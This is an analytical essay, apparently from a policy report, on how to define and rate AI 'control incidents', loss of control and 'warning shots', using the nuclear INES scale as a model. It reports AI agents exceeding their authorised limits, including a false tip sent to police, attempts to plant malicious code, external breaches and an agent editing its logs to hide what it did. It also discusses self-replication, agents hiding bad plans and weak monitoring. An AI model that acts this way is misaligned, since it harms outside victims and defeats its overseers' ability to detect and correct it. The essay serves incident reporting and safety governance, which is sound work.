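TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that NIST's guidance neglects outsiders who never agreed to take part in an AI evaluation, such as the Philadelphia police. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that in about half of them the actions reached an outside party. The guidance was written for people training or testing agents, which none of those outsiders were doing at the time.

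This criticism is only partly fair. The guidance asks operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised, including those who were not its final target. But an operator can't do this until it notices what its agent did. Claude sent the false tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, and it notified the police on 8 October. TechRadar says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so a victim who hears late may have little left to investigate.

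To the victim, the event is an intrusion, and they can report it as a cybersecurity incident without knowing why the agent did it. A complete record would link that report to the operator's report.

### How much control must be lost

A control incident can be over within minutes. **Loss of control** usually means something much worse, but definitions differ on how severe it must be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

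*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 defines loss of control far more broadly. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that behaves contrary to instructions, deviates from established rules or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this covers both Haiku's repeated form and the AISI incident. The think tank's definition would exclude the AISI incident because AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

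Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also provide a scale of warning levels that draws on seven indicators. These include deception, manipulation and "unauthorized resource acquisition", which means gaining access or other resources beyond authorised limits.

| Level | Signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
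| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied this scale to three disclosures from that summer, including AISI's and the Hugging Face breach. It placed them at Level 2 because the agents had acted on real systems and every case involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

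The incidents could arguably be rated lower or higher than Level 2. All of them began in evaluations, which might suggest Level 1. But the think tank itself found three indicators in AISI's case, and AISI reports that the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, both of which are among the signs listed at Level 4. The case falls well short of Level 4 if that level requires every sign, because AISI found no harm, but Level 2 looks too low if one sign is enough.

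### Catching danger before harm

Whether AISI's agent succeeded in planting malicious code depended on the maintainer. If the maintainer had been tired and approved the code, the agent's conduct up to that point would have been the same, but the consequences could have been much worse. A definition that requires harm would cover the event only if the code had been approved, although the agent's behaviour is equally worrying in both cases to anyone trying to understand it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

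Verifying that an agent broke a limit is also easier than judging how close an event came to causing harm. An operator can compare the agent's logged actions with what the agent was allowed to do, without waiting for news from a hospital or police force. This works best when the limits are explicit, and under the October guidance operators should define each agent's boundaries in advance. It works less well for control near-misses, since someone still has to decide whether a breach was "reasonably foreseeable".

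Without a category for such events, companies may not treat them as incidents. Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, which carries a security vendor's comments, says OpenAI first classed one event as a case of model misalignment rather than a security incident. As a result, the event became public only when researchers published their findings.

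Eurasia Review proposes a short shared record to prevent this. The record would list the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond that assignment, the evidence, how people detected and contained those actions, and any effect on outsiders. Guesses about what the agent intended would go in a separate part.

### Trivial disobedience and obedient harm

A definition based on broken limits depends on the limits each operator chooses. An agent with unrestricted internet access has fewer rules to break than one that may visit only ten websites, so a careful company could report more control incidents than a careless one. Counting implicit limits helps only a little, because the careless company also helps decide what it implicitly expected.

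The definition could also count many trivial acts of disobedience. Some of Claude's unintended actions, for example, only got around length limits on tools that fetch web pages. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. With a low threshold for "significant", reviews on that scale could produce many trivial reports, but a high threshold could let a company dismiss an embarrassing event as insignificant.

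Small acts of disobedience may still be worth recording, as the FAA records a lone truck on an empty runway. AISI's agents and Anthropic's were all trying to finish a task when they exceeded their limits. But nobody has shown that models that often ignore small restrictions are more likely to ignore important ones. The guidance recommends severity scoring, which would at least separate minor cases from serious ones.

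Systems that cause harm while following instructions are a more serious problem for this view. The original dosing system never acts against its instructions, so sixty patients can die at (e) without a control incident. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo also did what the analyst asked, but got the answer wrong. An agent that attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions does not cause a control incident either.

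These cases show that behaviour cannot be the only test of an AI incident. The three agencies did not propose that it should be, and NIST is considering separate guidance on malfunction and misuse. But others may use the term "control incident" for purposes it does not suit. If an insurer asked the maker of the dosing software only about control incidents, the company could truthfully report none in the year that sixty patients died.

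## Warning shots, and whether the term names anything

A **warning shot** is an event that people take as a sign of much worse to come, early enough for them to act on it. Unlike "near miss" and "control incident", the term implies a claim about the future. AISI's logs can show that an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public project, but not whether later agents will do something far worse. OpenAI used the term in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The term often comes up in arguments about whether governments will act on AI in time.

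### Three meanings

People use "warning shot" for at least three kinds of event:

- an **alarming event**, meaning anything involving AI that makes people worry about what comes next (some people count the release of ChatGPT in November 2022)
- a **harmless warning**, which reveals a danger without doing damage, as when AISI's agent failed to get its code approved
- a **limited disaster**, which kills people or does great damage but falls far short of the worst that AI might do

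Some of the disagreement about warning shots comes from using the term for both harmless warnings and limited disasters. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that there will be none, but is talking about harmless warnings, which Gwern expects people to dismiss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term for a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work. Someone could therefore agree with Gwern and still expect a limited disaster.

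Other writers use the term more broadly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) treats warning shots as tangible evidence that AI systems seek power in unintended ways, whether the event is harmless or deadly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) applies the term to its scale of warning levels for loss of control, which includes laboratory findings. By that standard there have already been many warning shots, but if the term requires thousands of deaths, there may have been none.

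### The case for the term

People who talk about warning shots usually hope that events will persuade those whom arguments about AI risk have not. There is some evidence that such arguments do fail. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. They debated for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

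The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments, but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

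If it takes an event to persuade people, it makes sense to agree on a response before one happens. Afterwards, officials may panic, companies will defend themselves, and public attention may last only a few weeks. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes the questions of which events would matter to which decision-makers, and whether researchers could set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. A good laboratory demonstration might persuade people without anyone dying.

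Carlsmith adds that early warning shots are better than late ones, because they are easier to control and leave more time to understand the problem. Warning shots may also become rarer as AI systems become more capable, even if the systems are no safer. A less capable system might reveal a bad plan that a more capable one would hide, so a long period without warning shots could mean either that systems are safer or that they are better at hiding bad plans.

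### "A conclusion, not a fact"

Gwern objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When soldiers at a checkpoint fire over a car and then kill the driver, people call it a shooting, not a warning shot. By definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the danger can point to the lack of harm.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It plainly couldn't do either, so many people found the threats funny. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and "free Sydney" became a joke. A system that is too weak to do harm doesn't seem frightening, much like a small child who makes threats. Each harmless event can then reassure people, as near misses sometimes do.

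Gwern concludes that the usual definition is circular, because people are promising to be convinced by whatever event convinces them.

Many people use "warning shot" to mean a limited disaster, on the scale of a successful terrorist attack, that politicians could not ignore. But people can agree that a disaster happened and still disagree about what it warned them of. If a criminal gang released an AI agent that did a trillion dollars of damage, one minister might call it a warning about AI and another a warning about cybercrime. In the hospital example, the sixty deaths at (e) would probably be reported one hospital at a time, and one hospital might blame a software update while another blamed a shortage of staff.

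Gwern is right about how people usually discuss harmless warnings, but the circularity is avoidable. It arises because nobody has said in advance what would count as a warning shot. "Near miss" also requires a judgement about what might have happened, and in aviation, listing examples beforehand helped make that judgement workable.

### Why no fire alarm will sound

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes a related argument about a different kind of signal. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had smoke enter a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

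Yudkowsky argues that people check whether others look worried, but see only people trying to look calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is approaching, but none that will serve as an alarm. When a machine does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even insiders misjudge how close a technology is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

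*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer from AISafety.info, distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots. A fire alarm concerns how capable AI has become, while a warning shot usually involves damage or misbehaviour, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow.

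In 2024, Google DeepMind's system was one point short of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. People still disagreed about how near AGI was, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

This argument gives little reason to doubt that warning shots will happen. An AI system could kill 10,000 people and still leave it unclear how near AGI is. Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment still applies, because an official who thinks an event is serious may wait to see whether other officials agree.

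Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, disputes the comparison with real fire alarms. According to AISafety.info's summary, Grace argues that people often ignore real alarms, that the main function of those alarms is not to create common knowledge, and that there are many other ways to overcome the fear of looking foolish. If Grace is right, the lack of an agreed alarm matters less than Yudkowsky thinks.

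### Waiting as an excuse

A person who plans to act after the first warning shot can do nothing today and still feel prudent. In the early days of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. Waiting for an unspecified future event makes it similarly easy to keep postponing action.

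Yudkowsky also proposes a "law of continued failure", which holds that an institution incompetent enough to ignore a large and obvious problem will not suddenly become competent after one more shock. This is too strong as a general law, since the 1974 TWA crash led to a much better system for reporting close calls. But aviation already had investigators, regulators and airlines that wanted to prevent crashes, and Yudkowsky allows that a shock can help an institution that already does most things right.

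Some campaigners also find it callous to hope for deaths because deaths would make an argument easier to win. They add that people can recognise what an event means only if they already understand the danger, so someone still has to persuade them beforehand with the evidence available.

Waiting can still be reasonable, because legislators who don't yet understand a danger may write rules that address the wrong thing. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write workable rules. This condition is sensible, but it is hard to distinguish from procrastination unless someone specifies what evidence would meet it.

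### An imagined disaster

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would revise their estimates if various events happened by 2030. One of these events was a "warning shot", defined as an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days.

They also asked about "escalating warning shots", meaning two disasters within three years. The first had to cause at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the second at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The last two rows concern a harmless warning, in which evaluators find that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

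| Imagined event | Time per forecast | Sceptics: without the event | Sceptics: with it | Concerned: without the event | Concerned: with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster | About 10 minutes | 0.10% | 0.25% | 22% | 32% |
| Two escalating disasters | About 10 minutes | 0.10% | 0.32% | 23% | 37% |
| Two escalating disasters | About an hour | 0.10% | 1.3% | 23% | 17% |
| Evaluators' finding | About 10 minutes | 0.15% | 0.25% | 12% | 20% |
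| Evaluators' finding | About an hour | 0.10% | 1.0% | 23% | 25% |

After a disaster that killed more than 10,000 people, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.25%, which is a small increase in absolute terms but two and a half times the estimate without a disaster. Their estimate for two disasters was thirteen times as high when they had an hour to think.

Arithmetic is part of the explanation. The median sceptic gave one such disaster a 3% chance of happening by 2030. Someone who holds that view and puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.10% can't consistently raise the estimate above about 3.3% after a disaster, because 3% of 3.3% accounts for the whole 0.10%. The sceptics' 0.25% was well below that limit, so they must have had other reasons too.

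Sceptics tended to argue that society would respond well to early signs of harm, which may be one reason their estimates of extinction risk changed only slightly. Someone who believes warning shots work, and so expects governments to clamp down after 10,000 deaths, might reasonably become only slightly more worried about extinction after such an event.

The same reasoning might explain why the concerned group's estimate fell to 17% when they spent an hour on the two disasters. Some of them said a likely policy response was one reason they lowered their estimates after the evaluators' finding.

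The quick forecasts also suggest that a harmless warning can be as persuasive as a disaster. The median sceptic's estimate was the same, 0.25%, after one disaster as after the evaluators' finding. This counts against Gwern's argument, but the question told participants exactly what the evaluators had found, and real evidence would be easier to dispute.

The study can't show how the public or politicians would react. It had only 11 people in each group, and they were predicting how they would react to an imagined event. It also measured beliefs about extinction, not support for new laws. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A politician might likewise demand strict rules after 10,000 deaths without thinking about extinction.

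### Why a race might continue

Even if a disaster changed everyone's beliefs, companies might keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why with a mathematical model of competing AGI developers.

Suppose a company thinks AGI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. The expected harm is the same whether the company or its rival wins the race, so it doesn't affect how much the company prefers winning to losing. A warning shot might convince the company that the disaster would be ten times as bad, but the company would still have just as much reason to race.

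The result can be worse if the company trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10% for its own AGI and 20% for the rival's, then the worse the disaster looks, the more important it seems to build AGI first. In the model, a warning shot would then speed up the race, unless it led governments to change the incentives, for instance by making developers liable for harm.

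This conclusion depends on the assumption that somebody will finish the race. If all the competitors could stop together, and each could check that the others had stopped, the expected harm from a disaster would depend on what they did. A warning shot might persuade them to agree to this.

### Disasters and treaties

Chernobyl is the standard example of a disaster that produced international agreements. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September, countries had adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other covers emergency assistance.

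The treaties came quickly partly because they were modest. Neither limited the building of reactors or set binding safety standards. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and the Soviet Union was already a member of the agency. The accident showed that a government had failed to warn its neighbours, a specific failure with a remedy that other governments could accept.

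Other events had very different results.

| Event | International response |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979: a partial meltdown in the US with a negligible release of radiation | No treaty, but voluntary IAEA safety reviews from 1982 |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, 1987, which restricted the chemicals responsible |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, 2005 |
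| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | A non-binding action plan |
| Ebola outbreak in West Africa, 2014 | No new treaty |
| Covid-19 pandemic, from 2020 | The WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the US or direct powers of enforcement |

Severity alone doesn't explain these results. Fukushima has the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international nuclear scale, but it produced no treaty. The ozone hole was closer to a harmless warning than to a disaster, yet it helped bring about one of the most successful environmental treaties.

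Much of the work on ozone depletion also came before researchers reported the ozone hole. Scientists had proposed in 1974 that certain chemicals were destroying ozone, and governments had signed a framework convention two months before the report was published. The chemical company DuPont dropped its opposition to regulation once it had profitable substitutes.

A disaster may lead to a treaty when its cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a suitable institution exists, a remedy is ready and the major powers want a deal. These five explanations are tentative, because they rest on only seven cases and it is easy to find explanations that fit once the outcomes are known. If they are right, that is discouraging for AI, where causes are often disputed and the major powers are rivals.

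The choice of cases is also a problem. People remember Chernobyl partly because so much followed it, and an accident that led to nothing is less likely to be listed. A fairer study would first set a rule for selecting cases. It might take every outbreak since 1950 that killed at least 1,000 people in more than one country, and count how many led to a treaty within five years. It would also have to consider treaties that countries signed without a disaster prompting them, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

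The length of time over which responses are counted matters too. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and operators around the world copied the model after Chernobyl. A count that ended in 1985 would not have included the copying abroad.

Chernobyl may not have been a warning shot, since a nuclear accident can hardly be much worse. The response to it shows that governments can act quickly after a catastrophe, but not that they would act on a sign of one.

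Smaller events have already changed national policies on AI. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) attributes several policy shifts to high-profile incidents. Its examples include opposition to discriminatory algorithms in the UK's visa system, a law on AI in job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. None of these required mass deaths, but they were also fairly easy changes that one government could make alone, unlike an agreement to slow the development of the most powerful AI.

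### How to make the label checkable

Anyone who predicts a warning shot could name three things beforehand: the event, the belief it should change and the action it should trigger. For example, a government and an AI company might agree on the following:

- **Event:** before the end of 2027, an independent evaluator confirms that one of the company's agents copied itself, without instructions, to a computer outside the company's control and ran there for a day.
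- **Belief:** the company can shut down any agent it runs.
- **Action:** the company cuts off that model's internet access within 24 hours, and restores it only when the evaluator has found and fixed the cause.

Existing schemes have some of these parts. Rosenberg and colleagues specified an event and a belief, but no action. California's SB 53 specifies events and requires a report, but doesn't specify what anyone should conclude from one. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale lists warning signs, and its *Q&A* explains that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. It calls for a "calibrated intervention" but leaves policymakers to decide what to do.

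Naming the belief would require both sides to say what evidence, if any, would change it. A sceptic who would not change any belief after the agent copied itself would have to name another event that would be enough, or admit that none would. Someone worried about AI should become a little less worried if 2027 ends without such an event, provided evaluators were looking for one. The concerned group in Rosenberg's study similarly accepted that they would be less worried if evaluators had not found dangerous abilities by 2030.

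A list made in advance will miss some dangers, because AI could fail in ways nobody has thought of. An unlisted event might still justify action, but nobody could claim to have predicted it.

Campaigners may also exaggerate a weak event, or even stage one, to trigger the agreed action, while a company has an incentive to deny that the event happened, so somebody else has to decide. Rosenberg and colleagues left this to a panel for their question about escalating disasters, and required more than 80% of its members to agree that the event would not have happened without recent advances in AI. They planned to draw the panel from researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and had helped to recruit the concerned group. A government would need a panel that sceptics also trusted.

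## Whether one severity scale can rank AI incidents, and what the nuclear scale shows

A list of warning shots drawn up in advance separates events that trigger a response from those that don't. A severity scale ranks all of them, so officials can compare a deleted database with a patient's death. The nuclear industry has had such a scale since 1990, and the 2011 Fukushima accident tested it publicly.

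### The levels and the three criteria

Several nuclear accidents drew international press coverage in the 1980s, but countries had no common way to tell the public how serious each one was. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts, who built the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The experts drew on French and Japanese schemes and used earthquake scales as a model. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out the levels and the rules for rating an event.

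| Level | Name | Group | Meaning or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | Neither | No safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | Incident | Weakened safeguards only |
| 2 | Incident | Incident | Weaker safeguards still, or minor consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | Incident | The most serious loss of safeguards, or limited consequences |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Accident | One death from radiation |
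| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Accident | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

The designers of the nuclear scale wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. In theory, that makes Chernobyl about a thousand times as severe as an event that killed one person. A "serious incident" on this scale need not have harmed anyone, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the term only for events that did harm.

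Officials rate each event on up to three criteria, and the highest result becomes its level:

- **People and the environment:** after a large release, the rating depends on how much radioactive material escaped. Otherwise, it depends on the doses people received and how many people received them.
- **Radiological barriers and controls:** this covers damage inside a large facility, such as a reactor core that melts while the structure around it holds in the radioactive material.
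- **Defence in depth:** this covers failures among the layers of safeguards that prevent an accident, even if the failures have no consequences.

Radiation doses alone would be a poor measure of a large accident's severity, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low and make a bad accident look minor.

INES covers only radiation safety in civilian uses. It does not apply to a fatal fall at a nuclear plant or to the deliberate exposure of people to radiation. As of 2014, it also left out harm to patients from medical procedures, according to the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014). If the hospital's software had recommended ten times the right dose of radiation, rather than ten times the right dose of a drug, the patients' deaths would not have had an INES rating.

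### How a near miss gets a level

Most nuclear events have no actual consequences. If officials rated these events on consequences alone, they would all be at Level 0, and one stuck valve would get the same rating as the failure of every backup pump.

The defence-in-depth criterion separates such events. For a research reactor, or a power reactor that is shut down, officials start with the worst that could happen if every safeguard failed. They then count the independent layers of safeguards that remained, and rate the event higher if there were few. For a power reactor in operation, they also consider whether the event tested the safeguards and, if not, how likely such a test was. They can add a level if the event revealed poor procedures, a weak safety culture or a single cause that could disable several safeguards. Cynthia Jones of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the criterion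 in Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* as "how close the event was to causing a problem".

On the nuclear scale, a near miss can be rated Level 3 at most, because it only made an accident more likely. It can be rated Level 3 only where the failure of every safeguard could cause an accident at Level 5 or above. The limit is lower for activities such as transporting a small radioactive source for medical use.

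This resembles the way aviation investigators grade close calls, but it also puts near misses and deaths on the same scale. The disadvantage is that no near miss can rank as high as one death. On an AI scale with the same limit, the US military's near-boarding of a Chinese ship would rank below a single fatal overdose, even if it had come close to starting a war. The limit stops people from inflating a rating by imagining the worst, but it makes some very dangerous events rank too low.

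### Why Fukushima ended level with Chernobyl

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The instruments failed within hours, so nobody knew how badly the fuel was damaged or how much radioactive material had escaped. The IAEA later worked out which ratings the evidence from those first days could support:

- The loss of cooling was enough for Level 3.
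- The state of the reactor cores could have justified anything up to Level 5.
- The unknown release could have justified anything up to Level 7.

Japan issued exact provisional ratings for the Fukushima accident, although the most accurate rating would have been "between Levels 3 and 7". World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) reports that officials first recorded eight separate events at two plants. By 18 March, they had rated three of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors at Level 5 and a fourth, whose fuel pool had lost cooling, at Level 3. On 12 April, they replaced the three Level 5 ratings with a single Level 7, as the IAEA (2011) reported that day.

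Officials changed the rating after getting new estimates of the total release, which Japan's economy ministry (METI) published in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). The plant had not got worse in the days before the change, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident*. The table gives the estimates in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, converted to the equivalent amount of iodine-131. It also includes a June 2011 figure that Japan's Ministry of the Environment uses.

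| | Release (terabecquerels) |
|---|---|
| Approximate threshold for Level 7 | 50,000 |
| Fukushima, nuclear regulator's estimate | 370,000 |
| Fukushima, Nuclear Safety Commission's estimate | 630,000 |
| Fukushima, government figure from June 2011 | 770,000 |
| Chernobyl | 5,200,000 |

Combining the three reactors into one event probably doesn't explain the rise to Level 7, because even a third of the lowest estimate is more than twice the threshold for that level.

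Chernobyl released about 7 to 14 times as much radioactivity as Fukushima, but both accidents are Level 7 because that level has no upper limit. If the scale continued in tenfold steps, Level 8 would start at 500,000 terabecquerels and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would be at Level 9, and Fukushima at Level 7 or 8, depending on the estimate of its release.

Many people took the new rating to mean that Fukushima was as bad as Chernobyl. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?*, risk consultant David Ropeik said the scale was "making things worse" if it further confused an already stressed public.

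### Smythe's alternative scale

The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a replacement within months, in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale* (2011). Smythe objected to the ceiling at Level 7 and called INES a public relations tool, but his most serious complaint was that INES mixes up magnitude and intensity. For an earthquake, magnitude measures size at the source, and intensity measures effects at a particular place. An earthquake under an empty ocean can have a high magnitude and harm nobody.

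Smythe's scale measures only magnitude, with the formula M = log₁₀(20R), where R is the release to the atmosphere in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or its equivalent. A release of 500 terabecquerels gives a magnitude of 4, and ten times as much gives 5. The scale has no maximum. Chernobyl scores 8.0 and Fukushima 7.5.

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of the release, so it can't settle disputes about how much was released. Smythe used about 1.6 million terabecquerels for Fukushima, roughly twice the government's figure from June 2011. The regulator's figure of 370,000 would give a magnitude of 6.9. Smythe's scale also gives Three Mile Island 7.9, above Fukushima, although the usual view is that its release was negligible. In *Nuclear accidents*, a summary for general readers, Smythe argues that US authorities suppressed evidence of how severe the Three Mile Island accident was.

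Smythe also dislikes the scale's vocabulary. The manual does not use the words "catastrophe" or "disaster", and Smythe considers "event" practically meaningless. The IAEA presumably wanted a neutral word, as the AI Incident Database did when it chose "incident". But a neutral word for a reactor explosion can sound like an attempt to play it down.

### Do the levels really rise tenfold?

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compared INES levels with what accidents cost. It collected 174 nuclear accidents and estimated the total economic damage from each, counting every death as a loss of $6 million. Only 72 of the accidents had an INES rating.

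On average, damage rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each level, not ten. Fukushima was so costly that it would need a rating of 10.6 to fit the trend. Events at Levels 3 and 4 did not clearly differ in cost, although the line between those levels is supposed to separate incidents from accidents.

The levels correspond no better to the amount of radioactive material released. In a smaller set of accidents with known releases, Wheatley and colleagues found a trend that implies the amount released rises roughly fiftyfold with each level. The size of a step between levels therefore depends heavily on what one measures.

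Accidents in the collection were also much more likely to have a rating if they happened in Western Europe (about 74%) than in North America (20%). Counting only rated accidents would therefore give a misleading picture of where accidents happen.

### The reply that INES is for communication

Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that INES does not define its levels by monetary loss. The IAEA describes INES as a communication tool and advises against using it to compare the safety of plants, companies or countries. Serious events are too rare for such comparisons, and countries differ in how they report minor ones.

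Despite this advice, the IAEA has seen some operators include INES ratings in performance schemes, which put pressure on staff to justify lower ratings. Staff can also spend a long time arguing over whether an event is Level 0 or Level 1, although in either case the public only needs to know that it was minor.

This answers the complaint about statistics well, but it does not excuse the confusion over Fukushima, since the scale's main purpose is to inform the public. Dalton (2012) reports in *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications* that attendees at a Madrid conference heard that INES had failed as a communications tool during the accident.

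The IAEA's 2014 guidance has a sensible approach for officials who don't yet know how bad an accident is. They can call it "at least Level 3", for example, and explain what they are trying to find out. They should avoid changing the rating too often, because frequent changes may make people think that nobody understands the situation.

Too many ratings can also confuse people. Dalton (2013) reported in *IAEA Document Reveals Concerns Over Fukushima Communications* that the IAEA advised Japan that year to plan how it would explain a possibly long series of low-level incidents during Fukushima's recovery. A company that published a rating for every minor AI fault might have the same problem.

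### Existing severity scales for AI

Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way to classify AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare how companies and countries sort them. The scales people use, or could use, measure different things.

| Scale | What a higher level means |
|---|---|
| OECD reporting form | Worse harm, with separate options for harm that has not happened |
| Medication-error index | The error got further, or had a worse outcome for one patient |
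| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Worse harm, as judged by a language model |
| Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels | Stronger signs that people are losing control of AI |

Adding or comparing levels across these scales would make no sense. Even within one scale, people may disagree about an incident's level, as the MIT tracker's two reviewers did.

Some proposals for AI borrow other ideas from nuclear safety. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that US nuclear plants must report many events that did not come close to causing harm. In 2024, for example, a utility reported that one plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. The paper proposes that AI companies report early signs of threats to national security in a similar way, which would set a threshold for reporting but would not rank incidents by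 severity.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes five levels of defence in depth at nuclear plants, from careful design and construction at the first to emergency response outside the plant at the fifth. A higher level means a later stage of protection, not necessarily a worse event, but an INES-style scale would need to count these safeguards.

### What would stand in for barriers and safeguards

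The table suggests how the three nuclear criteria might translate to the hospital's dosing software and to an AI agent with internet access.

| Nuclear criterion | Dosing software | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Patients injured or killed | People or organisations harmed by its actions |
| Barriers and controls | A wrong order gets past the software's own dose limit | The agent leaves the network its operator assigned to it, or someone copies its weights |
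| Defence in depth | Whether the pharmacist and nurse could still catch the error | Whether monitoring, human approval and shutdown still worked |

The translation works fairly well for the hospital, because its safeguards are few and familiar. The unused fault (a) might be Level 1. The error the pharmacist caught (b) might be Level 2, because the nurse could still have noticed it. The overdose that left a patient unharmed (c) might be Level 3, because no safeguard remained. One death (d) would be Level 4. If Level 5 began at ten deaths and Level 6 at a hundred, the sixty deaths (e) would be Level 5, as would an event that just exceeded California's threshold of 50 casualties. Unlike the medication-error index, this scale would put (d) and (e) at different levels.

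An AI agent is much harder to rate than a nuclear reactor. A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, so engineers can estimate the worst possible release. Nobody can estimate the worst outcome for a general-purpose model, which might draft a letter for one user and help another attack a power grid. Without an agreed worst case, it is unclear what the highest rating for a near miss should be.

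It is also hard to know whether an AI system's safeguards are independent. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may miss the same problems and so provide only one safeguard. INES partly allows for this by raising an event's rating by one level when failures have a common cause, but applying that rule to AI would require knowing which safeguards fail together.

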